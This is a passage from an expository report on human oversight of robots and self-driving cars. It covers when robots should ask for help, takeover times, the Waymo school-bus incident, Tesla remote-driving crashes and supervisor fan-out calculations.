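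The threshold is higher when the supervisor is less helpful. If the robot fails 20% of the time after this person's help, it should call only when *p* is above 22%. A robot with a 15% chance of failure should therefore call the first supervisor but not the second. If help makes no difference, *p* equals *q* and the robot should not call, however serious the failure. Novices in the tunnel study came close to making no difference, as their waypoints did not significantly change the area the robot covered.

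The oldest version of the rule, Chow's rule, was published in 1970 and is explained in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). It applies to a program that may decline to classify something for a fixed penalty. If that penalty is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) identifies this as the special case in which the helper is always right. In the notation above, *q* is zero and the threshold is *c*/*L*.

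A real supervisor's *q* also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and hands over fewer cases when the expert's accuracy declines. It outperformed systems that assumed constant accuracy, although the experts in these tests were simulated. In practice, such a system can measure the expert's accuracy only on the cases it hands over, and only if somebody later checks the answers.

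Interruptions are also more disruptive at some times than at others. In the late 1990s, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* derived similar thresholds for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, opened the calendar when it was high, and asked the user when it was in between. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut's threshold for acting should be higher then. By the same reasoning, a warehouse robot should need a stronger reason to call a supervisor who is already clearing a jam elsewhere.

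The rule has two weaknesses in practice. It treats each call as a separate event, so *c* understates the harm of an unnecessary call if such calls make the supervisor slower to answer later ones. The rule also requires an estimate of *p*, and the robot needs a way to obtain one.

### Fixed thresholds

The simplest robots call for help when something easy to measure crosses a limit set by an engineer, without estimating *p*. In a recent experiment with an exploring robot, one rule raised an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds. A second rule raised one if the explored area did not grow over 10 seconds. The second rule could catch a robot that keeps moving but retraces its path, the failure that most participants in the tunnel study overlooked.

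Supervisors can easily understand such rules, and engineers can check them. However, 12 seconds without movement may mean that the robot is wedged against a rock or planning a difficult turn. The rules also don't account for whether the person on call can help.

### Calibrated uncertainty and KnowNo

Many newer robots use a large language model to plan their actions, and the model can attach a probability to each option it considers. These probabilities are unreliable because language models are often confidently wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns the probabilities into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

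Their main example is a kitchen robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, lettered A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses between the letters, and the probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score.
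3. Before the robot goes into use, engineers collect 400 example scenarios and label the correct option in each. They subtract the correct option's score from 1, so a large result means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
4. They sort the 400 results and choose a cut-off according to the success rate they want. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st smallest result.
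5. In a new scenario, the robot subtracts each option's score from 1 and keeps the options whose results do not exceed the cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

If the cut-off is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, it is the only option left, so the robot goes ahead.

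The number 341 comes from a ranking argument. If the new scenario is drawn from the same source as the 400 examples, its result is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 401. The chance that it falls within the cut-off is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues set the cut-off a little more cautiously, so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for the particular examples they drew. For plans with several steps, they used the model's lowest score for a correct step as the score for the whole plan.

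If the person always answers correctly, the robot will then choose the right step in at least 85% of new scenarios. This holds even with a poor language model, because a poor model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

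The guarantee still allows the robot to miss some calls for help. The correct option may fall outside the set in up to 15% of scenarios, and if the set then contains only one wrong option, the robot carries it out without asking. The 15% is an average, so the robot could stay within it and still fail regularly in one kind of scenario. The method also treats all failures alike, whether the result is a spoiled lunch or a kitchen fire. The engineer chooses an acceptable failure rate, whereas the decision rule above would weigh the loss from each failure.

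The guarantee also does not cover physical failures. It assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever it decides to do. In the kitchen tests, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed the task only 76% of the time.

Even a modest guarantee can require many calls. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, with a target of 75%. The robot completed 74% of the tasks with help, compared with 38% without it, but it asked for help in 92% of the trials. A simpler method with the same rate of correct plans asked for help in every trial.

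Later work has mostly tried to relax KnowNo's assumptions or reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the language model write an explanation before it scores the options, because conformal prediction is less effective when the model reasons badly. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams of robots, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planning model. KnowNo assumes that the user answers every question correctly, so *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) looks for questions that people find easy to answer.

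Deciding when to call for help has been harder for movements than for plans. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, so it has no short list of options to offer a person. Its errors often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from a carrot. *SAFE* (2025) gives such a robot a running failure score and uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for flagging a failure, which can change during the task.

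### Learned policies

Engineers can also train a separate model to decide when to call for help. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) did this for a robot arm in a toy kitchen. Their small network detected patterns in the main model's uncertainty as it generated each movement. They trained one version on an expert's labels of every step at which the robot needed help, and another only on whether each attempt eventually succeeded, which is much easier to record.

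Karli and colleagues compared both with conformal prediction, which they set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The conformal prediction figures are for the version that used the spread of the model's probabilities and the expert's labels.

| Method | Steps needing help that triggered a call | Calls that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 82% | 32% |
| Network trained on the expert's step labels | 78% | 80% |
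| Network trained on final outcomes | 19% | 85% |

Conformal prediction met its target, but about two-thirds of its calls were unnecessary. The network trained on step labels caught almost as many problems with far fewer false calls, which suggests that it had learned a better score. But it still averaged 0.71 calls per successful attempt, compared with 0.12 for the network trained on outcomes. In failed attempts, it first called for help at about the sixth step, roughly two steps earlier than the network trained on outcomes.

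All the methods did worse when Karli and colleagues moved the objects or introduced unfamiliar ones. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee here because the new scenes do not come from the same source as the examples used to set its threshold. It still caught most of the problems, but it made so many false calls for help that its overall accuracy was close to chance.

These methods estimate whether the robot is in trouble but not whether the supervisor can help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy that accounts for both. They used records of 134 episodes in simulated tunnels, gathered for the earlier study with 27 participants, and added simulated human interventions to make the data more varied. The policy receives a recent history of the robot's movement and progress, the time since its last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles.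 During training it also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make without an intervention and how much it would make after one. These predictions roughly correspond to *p* and *q* in the decision rule.

The policy learned by reinforcement, meaning it came to favour choices that had earned more points in the records. Each moment of progress earned one point and each moment without progress lost one. An alert that led to an intervention and new progress earned between 6 and 11 points. An alert lost one point if the human's help achieved nothing, or if nobody responded and the robot recovered anyway. These numbers reflect the designers' view of how serious an interruption is. A team that considered interruptions more serious would use a larger penalty and should get a robot that sends fewer alerts.

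In simulation, the robot explored more ground under the policy than under the fixed thresholds described above, whether the simulated human was a novice or an expert. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, which indicates that it was not simply recovering by itself.

They then asked 20 people to supervise a real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor site. Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from the fixed thresholds and one with alerts from the learned policy. Participants followed the robot on a map and could place waypoints to guide it. At the same time, they had to check a stream of images to confirm or reject the objects the robot had detected.

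| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Perceived workload (higher is worse) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more ground with the learned policy than with fixed thresholds, and its supervisors received 37% fewer alerts. The area explored and the workload differed significantly from those in the other two conditions. The differences in the number of alerts and their success rate were only just statistically significant. Recovery time, participants' trust in the robot and their ratings of how useful the alerts were did not differ significantly.

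The workload result supports putting supervisors on call when they have other work. People found the session without alerts the most demanding, even though nothing interrupted them, because they had to keep checking the robot while sorting images. Several described the alerts as reminders to return to the robot.

An alert counted as successful if help and measurable progress followed before the next alert or the end of the session. A policy that calls less often allows more time for this, which may account for part of its advantage in success rate. Even so, more than a third of its alerts did not succeed. The participants were mostly novices and supervised one robot at one site. Simulated experts benefited from the policy too, but they responded to every alert immediately, which real experts with other duties may not do.

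### What a useful call contains

The fixed-threshold alerts in the Spot study were generic messages asking the operator to intervene. A supervisor learns from such a message only that something may be wrong. A call for help should also give the supervisor as much situation awareness as possible in a few seconds.

When the depalletising robot calls for help with glossy film, the supervisor first needs the name of the task and a current image with the problem box marked. The supervisor also needs to know what the robot has already tried. If the robot reports that its gripper has lost its seal twice and marks the two spots, the supervisor knows not to suggest either spot again. The marks also help identify the cause, since two failures on loose film suggest a different remedy from two failures on flat cardboard. A KnowNo robot also lists the options it is choosing between, so the person can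 answer by picking one.

The call should also include the time left. If the arm can hold still safely and the lorry leaves in 40 minutes, the supervisor can finish another job first, and the interruption is less disruptive. LookOut also delayed its offers of help. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready to deal with their calendar when an email was long, so the program waited longer after longer messages. A robot about to block a doorway cannot delay its call.

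Calling early gives the supervisor more time but makes the call less reliable. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* explains that a danger may disappear after an early warning, which then counts as a false alarm. The message can reduce the harm from false alarms by making clear that the robot has predicted a problem but has not yet failed.

Finally, the supervisor needs to know what will happen if nobody answers. The arm might hold still, try a third spot or skip the box, with very different consequences. When several robots call at once, the supervisor can use this information to decide which can wait. An engineer who has to write "if you do not respond, the robot will…" also has to make sure that the robot does something safe. LookOut waited and then withdrew its question, which is harmless for a calendar. If a robot timed out and carried on with its best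 guess, the effect would be the same as if it had never called.

### Failures the robot does not recognise

Every method described here depends on some sign of trouble that the robot can detect. If the robot estimates its chance of failure at 1% when it is really 90%, it will carry on under the decision rule, and a more helpful supervisor or a more serious loss will do little to change that decision.

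Uncertainty is a poor guide to some failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) divides the failures of learned robots into two groups and presents a monitor, Sentinel, that looks for each separately. In the first group, the robot behaves erratically because it keeps switching between conflicting plans. Sentinel detects this by checking whether the robot's successive actions are consistent. In the second, the robot stalls or drifts off course while its outputs remain steady. A consistency check misses these failures, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check video of the robot for progress on the task.

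Most such monitors assess the current situation. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that predicts the result of the robot's next action, so that a warning can come before the robot acts. In the microwave example, the warning would come while the robot was still holding the metal bowl.

A monitor reduces the number of unrecognised failures, but it makes the same two errors as the robot and needs its own threshold. It may also be least reliable when the robot is, because an unfamiliar object can cause errors in both. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by training failure detectors on deliberately altered examples to make them more reliable in new conditions.

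Some failures will still get past both the robot and its monitor. If both mistake one product for another with a similar label, the pick looks like a success. The supervisor receives no call and has no reason to look, so the customer who opens the parcel may be the first to discover the mistake.

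## What happens when the supervisor steps in?

A supervisor who notices a failure, or is alerted to one, still has to do something useful about it, often within seconds. Suppose someone is reading a tablet while their car drives itself on the motorway. The lane markings disappear at roadworks, and the car sounds a chime for the person to take over. The takeover has six steps, and any of them can fail.

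| Step | What the driver has to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hear the chime | The driver has fallen asleep |
| Orient | Put the tablet down, look up, find the wheel and pedals | The tablet slides under the brake pedal |
| Understand | See that the lane narrows and shifts to the left | The driver sees the cones but misses the lorry alongside |
| Decide | Choose between braking and steering | The driver swerves when slowing down would be enough |
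| Act | Brake or steer by the right amount | The driver brakes too hard for the car behind |
| Hand back | Switch the automation on again once it can cope | The driver switches it on before the roadworks end |

The steps overlap, since a driver may brake before understanding why. They also apply to a remote supervisor, who orients by opening the right camera image and may act by clicking on a box.

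Most studies of takeovers cover only the period until the driver acts, although handing control back badly can undo a good intervention. When the supervisor of the depalletising robot clicks on a flat patch of film, the robot gets past one box. If the next layer has the same film and nobody has changed the robot's settings, the robot may fail again just after the supervisor has turned to something else.

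### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to take over, or from the first visible sign of trouble, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 85 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so its participants had little reason to hurry.

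Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over when they were holding a device, and one second less on their second takeover in an experiment. They responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a message shown only on a display, although few studies made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers who had to monitor the road took 2.14 seconds on average to take over, compared with 2.80 seconds for drivers of more automated cars, who were free to do other things. This suggests that watching saves a little time over being on call, but the two averages come largely from different experiments. They also leave out the main weakness of watching, which is that a driver may never notice the trouble and so have no takeover time to measure.

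People also take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers given 3 seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, while those given 7 seconds took 3.04 seconds. Takeover time therefore depends on how urgent people think the situation is as well as how fast they can act.

Zhang and colleagues finished their search in 2018, and only five of their 129 studies used a real car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles, some of them more recent, in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) and found that no single takeover time suits all situations. They also reported 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average from the mostly simulated studies. People in the manufacturers' cars may have been readier to take over than volunteers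 in a simulator, so neither average is a reliable guide to the other setting.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning to give, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. In one simulator experiment cited by Liang and colleagues, young drivers talking on the phone in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. A driver one standard deviation slower than average would need 4.9 seconds. With four seconds' warning, many ordinary drivers would still be looking for a way round the obstacle when the time ran out.

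### A fast takeover can be a bad one

Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10%. A driver who wrenches the wheel after one second therefore has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and brakes smoothly after three, even if the first driver steers into the path of a lorry.

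Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the 2019 analysis, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that it covered takeover time but not takeover quality. Researchers measure quality by how hard the driver braked, how far the car strayed from its lane, or how close it came to a collision.

Studies in the review by Liang and colleagues found that the time drivers need to get ready to use the controls changes little between situations, probably because it is largely a reflex. Regaining conscious control takes longer in some situations than in others. Quick hand movements are therefore weak evidence that the driver has understood what is ahead.

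Drivers given too little time take over quickly but poorly, and they tend to overreact. With more time, they control the car more steadily and have fewer accidents. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which the outcome improves as the time available exceeds what the driver needs, then gets worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who receives a request too early may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers propose that the car predict how long the individual driver will need and add a margin, though they say the idea needs further testing. The prediction would have to be right for slow drivers, who are most likely to run out of time.

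*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers with better situation awareness put their hands back on the wheel sooner but did not always take over sooner or better. It also reports that mental stress before the takeover made the result worse. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) lists visual load, mental load and understanding of the situation among the influences on takeover quality. A display that gives the supervisor more information could therefore make an intervention worse if reading it takes attention needed for steering.

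### Advice from a distance

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so any quick help must come from elsewhere. A remote assistant helps the car understand the situation and decide what to do, but the car still carries out the action. A remote driver understands, decides and acts through a video link.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls its method remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car sends a specific request for information, a remote agent replies, and the automated driving system uses or rejects the reply. Agents do not continuously monitor the cars, and about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. A separate American team deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

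Waymo has one exception. It told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that a trained employee could move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, with fixed steering angles, to clear a traffic lane. Waymo had not used this tool outside training, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, disputes the distinction between advising a car and driving it. He gives the example of an agent who tells a car what colour a traffic light is. In his view, that agent has done part of the driving, even without touching a steering wheel. Waymo describes the agent's reply as one additional input to the system, but Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal in a modern car is also one input to a computer.

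Waymo's distinction is still useful for some purposes, because a car that steers itself can brake for a cyclist without waiting for the agent to see them. But Koopman is right that the agent's answer can determine what the car does next, and the manoeuvre's safety then depends as much on the answer as on the steering.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer of this kind. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

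At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped to pick up children on a street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as state law required. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

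The NTSB calls these findings preliminary. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, and no final report had appeared by early November.

Of the six steps, the car managed the first ones, noticing the problem and stopping, and the intervention failed when the agent had to understand the scene. The NTSB has not yet explained why. The agent may have had a poor image or taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car had no way to tell which the agent meant. Separate questions about the bus and the signals might have made a strange answer to either easier to catch.

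The wrong "No" sent the empty car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer. A designer could allow for this difference by requiring a second agent to confirm a "No", or by keeping the car still until its own cameras no longer detect the stop arms.

The car would not necessarily have been safer without the human, because Waymo's software also had trouble with school buses. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles over a defect that could make them pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. It said it had finished installing the corrected software in November. In Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Reuters reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has since opened an inquiry into whether the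 correction worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the correction. The number that involved a remote agent has not been published, so it is unclear whether bad advice or bad software was the more common cause.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company's cars performed better around school buses than human drivers do. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in January had no connection with Waymo, so human drivers in Austin do not always perform well around school buses.

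### What the companies told a senator

It is hard to judge a single wrong answer without knowing how many answers the agents give. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies for that number in February 2026, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report is openly critical of the industry, but its figures come from the companies' own replies.

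The companies disclosed more about latency, the delay in the connection between car and agent. The figures below are one-way, and a dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Average delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 | – |
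| Motional, agent to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance. The limit should be less strict for a car that has already stopped. The remote agent needs several seconds to study an image and answer a question, so another tenth of a second makes little difference. The greater danger is that the scene changes while the agent is thinking. A child may step off the kerb after the image reaches the agent, and the car has to detect that itself.

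All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the Austin case a reason to doubt this. The claim is most plausible when the advice conflicts with something the car can measure, as when an agent tells it to drive forward and its sensors detect a wall. But a car usually asks for help because it cannot resolve a question itself, so it may have no good way to check the answer. The Waymo car requested help determining whether the bus's signals were active, and it received the wrong answer.

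The report also raises the possibility that the agent in the Austin case lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated image because of a slow connection. Waymo requires its overseas agents to hold only a local licence, which is reasonable to question, but this agent was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the agent's answer either, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

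### Driving from a distance

Delay matters much more when a distant person controls the car's movement. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators can drive a vehicle at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds, the delay that Waymo reports for its agents abroad. Tesla gave no figure for its own delay, so this distance is only an illustration.

The car would have moved 1.1 metres by the time the operator saw the picture. If the braking command took as long to travel back, the car would cover 2.2 metres before it began to respond, even if the operator reacted instantly. With a one-second reaction, the total would be about 6.7 metres. At 2 mph, the car would cover only 1.3 metres with the same delays, which helps to explain why companies that allow remote control restrict it to low speeds.

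Tesla's reports to NHTSA describe five collisions in which a remote operator had taken control, according to UA.News's summary of an analysis by the news site Electrek.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
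| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A rubbish skip | 1 mph |

In every case, the car hit a stationary object. In Dallas it had stopped between a concrete mixer and the SUV, and at 0.4 mph it would have moved less than 5 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. The operator may have had a poor view of the gap, which a faster connection would not improve. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both of the earliest collisions. In July 2025 the monitor had asked for help, and the car hit the fence while the operator was providing it. Both people were responsible for the car, but the operator had the controls while the monitor had the direct view of the fence.

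Nobody outside Tesla can turn these five collisions into a rate, because Tesla does not publish how often remote operators took control or how far they drove. The collisions make up five of Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports, but that share would rise if the software had fewer collisions of its own, even if the operators drove as before. Electrek (2026) cited estimates in July of about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, but fleet size does not show how often operators took control, since even a small fleet might request help often.

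A collision rate would also need careful interpretation, because remote operators take over cars that are already stuck in alleys or beside obstacles. Even if they drove well, they would probably hit more things per mile than software on an open road.

### Interventions that do not help

Other robots allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can run the same task with and without the human. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) analysed 16 missions in which teams of robots searched for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors. Four were earlier runs in natural caves. The other 12 formed a controlled experiment on an outdoor course in Brisbane, with two expert operators who had each worked on about 100 runs.

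In six of the 12 missions, the operator could redirect the robots or drive them directly. In the other six, the operator only confirmed what the robots had detected. Teams with an intervening operator found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 for the robots alone, and covered about 11% more ground. In one mission, the robots working alone could not get past a narrow gap that an operator had steered them through in the matching mission.

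The benefit of intervening was uneven. In the last four missions, both arrangements covered the same amount of ground, and in one pair of missions the robots alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner. Operators who could intervene were also slower to handle detected objects. On average, they took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at an object and then 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it for scoring. Operators who could not intervene took 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds.

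Steering the robots probably distracted operators from the list of detections, but the design of the experiment may have widened the difference. Each operator completed the same course first with steering and then without it, so they may have recognised objects faster the second time. In the missions without steering, they also could not correct a wrong label or location, so they had less to do. In a real search, confirming a survivor a minute or two sooner could matter more than covering a little extra ground.

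In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, expertise also affected when people intervened. The 11 novices placed their waypoint significantly earlier than the 16 more experienced participants did. Novices tended to act on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while more experienced participants gave the robot time to free itself. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem by then.

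The early interventions were often poorly aimed. In one tunnel, novices and participants with moderate experience sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty, while the most experienced directed it away from the place where it was stuck. Some of the novices' waypoints left the robot worse off than no intervention would have. Participants could set only one waypoint per tunnel, so they couldn't correct a bad one as they might in real work.

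Novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the most experienced group (6.8) and well above those with moderate experience (4.2). Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question, so the exact figures may not hold for a larger group. Still, an employer may learn very little by asking new supervisors whether they feel ready to take over.

The robot in the tunnels could wait without much harm, so waiting was often the better decision. Waiting to see whether the car recovers could be fatal for the driver at the roadworks. Rewarding supervisors for intervening quickly would suit the driver but encourage the novices' mistake of intervening too soon.

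### When stopping buys time

Once a robot has reached a minimal risk condition, the supervisor can go through the six steps without hurrying. The Waymo car in Austin was in a good position while it waited for an answer, because the law required it to stay where it was.

Several companies that replied to Markey said their cars often pull over to the side of the road if they lose contact with the remote agent. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that this assumes the car can get there without advice. A car that has contacted the agent because it cannot find a way round a blocked lane may have to stop where it is, and a poor connection then leaves it in traffic for longer.

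In another Waymo collision, in Santa Monica, California, a child ran into the road from between two cars. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped in the traffic lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Braking was plainly right, but the car could not safely stay where it stopped, and it took a person to move it.

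When a robot stops, the time its supervisor has to respond depends on how quickly the stopped robot becomes dangerous. A car on the hard shoulder may be safe for many minutes, while one that stops just beyond a blind bend may have only seconds before another driver arrives. If the supervisor usually takes a minute to answer, the car can't safely wait at the bend and must be able to keep moving slowly until it reaches a safer place.

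In a few cases, stopping the robot doesn't reduce the harm. If a robot arm has pinned a worker's hand against a pallet, the stop button prevents the arm from pressing harder but may also hold the hand in place. The supervisor then has to release the arm, and needs to have learned how before the emergency.

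## How many robots can one person back up?

A supervisor who looks after several robots may be busy with one when another stops. The number of robots one person can supervise effectively is called fan-out. A higher fan-out saves an employer more labour, so it is always tempting to estimate it generously.

### Calculating fan-out

The simplest estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works well unattended, and interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor takes to help it. Suppose a picking robot works for 20 minutes between problems and each problem takes one minute to solve. After helping the first robot, the supervisor has 20 minutes before it needs help again, enough to help 20 other robots for a minute each. With the first robot, that makes 21. In general,

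fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

This assumes that help begins the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell, in their work on drones, added wait time (WT), during which a robot has stopped working well but nobody is helping it yet. The supervisor may be busy with another robot, or may still be working out what has happened to this one. Their correction adds the wait to each intervention:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

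With a one-minute wait, each problem takes up two minutes instead of one. The supervisor can then deal with only ten other robots in 20 minutes, and fan-out falls from 21 to 11. If each problem took ten minutes to solve, the same wait would reduce fan-out only from 3 to 2.8. Supervisors who solve problems quickly therefore lose the most capacity to small delays.

Counting a robot's waiting time against the supervisor's capacity is easiest to justify when the supervisor spends that time reading the alert and studying the camera image, because the supervisor can't help another robot then. When a robot waits in a queue, the supervisor is already helping another one. Counting that wait still makes sense if the employer cares more about keeping the robots working than about keeping the supervisor busy.

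Wait time also depends on the number of robots, which the formula is meant to calculate. In a standard queueing model, if 21 robots each need help at random times, every 20 minutes on average, and the help takes a minute on average, each robot waits just over three minutes for it. With 11 robots, the average wait is about 45 seconds, and the supervisor is idle about half the time. That idle time keeps the wait short, although an employer who notices it may want to add more robots.

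### Dividing one person's attention

Averages can also hide how long a single intervention lasts. In the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, teams of robots with one human supervisor each searched unknown underground spaces for objects indicating human presence. Biggie and Heckman's *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* describes the final 60-minute run of the University of Colorado Boulder's team, which had four robots. Software made all the decisions except during two key interventions, which began 3 and 22 minutes into the run and took 14 minutes in total. In the first, the supervisor steered a robot through a narrow cave. In the second, the supervisor steered a robot through fog because a larger area to explore might lie beyond it. The two interventions significantly increased the area the team explored.

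Four robots working for an hour make 240 robot-minutes, so there were 113 minutes of unattended work for each seven-minute intervention. The first formula turns this into a fan-out of about 17. That figure is a poor basis for staffing a rescue, because it rests on only two interventions and a supervisor steering one robot through fog for several minutes can do little for 16 others. It also leaves out why the supervisor stepped in. The software had kept the robots out of the narrow cave because they were more likely to get stuck there, but the supervisor judged the risk worth taking. A robot that sensibly avoids a cave has a long neglect time, even though it would explore more with help.

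Underground robots may also be unable to reach their supervisor. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes the robots of Team CoSTAR, another competitor, which extended their own radio network as they explored and worked fully autonomously beyond its range. The supervisor could interact with a robot only while it was connected. Robots could return to the network or to a meeting point to exchange information, but a robot that got stuck out of range could not, and it might have to wait for the rest of the mission.

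When the supervisor is watching the robots, the wait also includes the time before they look at the right one. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 novices as each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots working in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. The screen showed six camera views, three for each robot. The researchers compared how often people switched their gaze to a robot during a given activity with the share of time the robot spent on that activity.

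Participants made disproportionately many of these switches to robots that were moving their grippers precisely or acting purposefully, and disproportionately few to robots that were driving around or standing idle. That is awkward for a supervisor, because a failed robot may be standing idle. One participant reported feeling bored when a robot got stuck and becoming interested again when it seemed to discover a new object.

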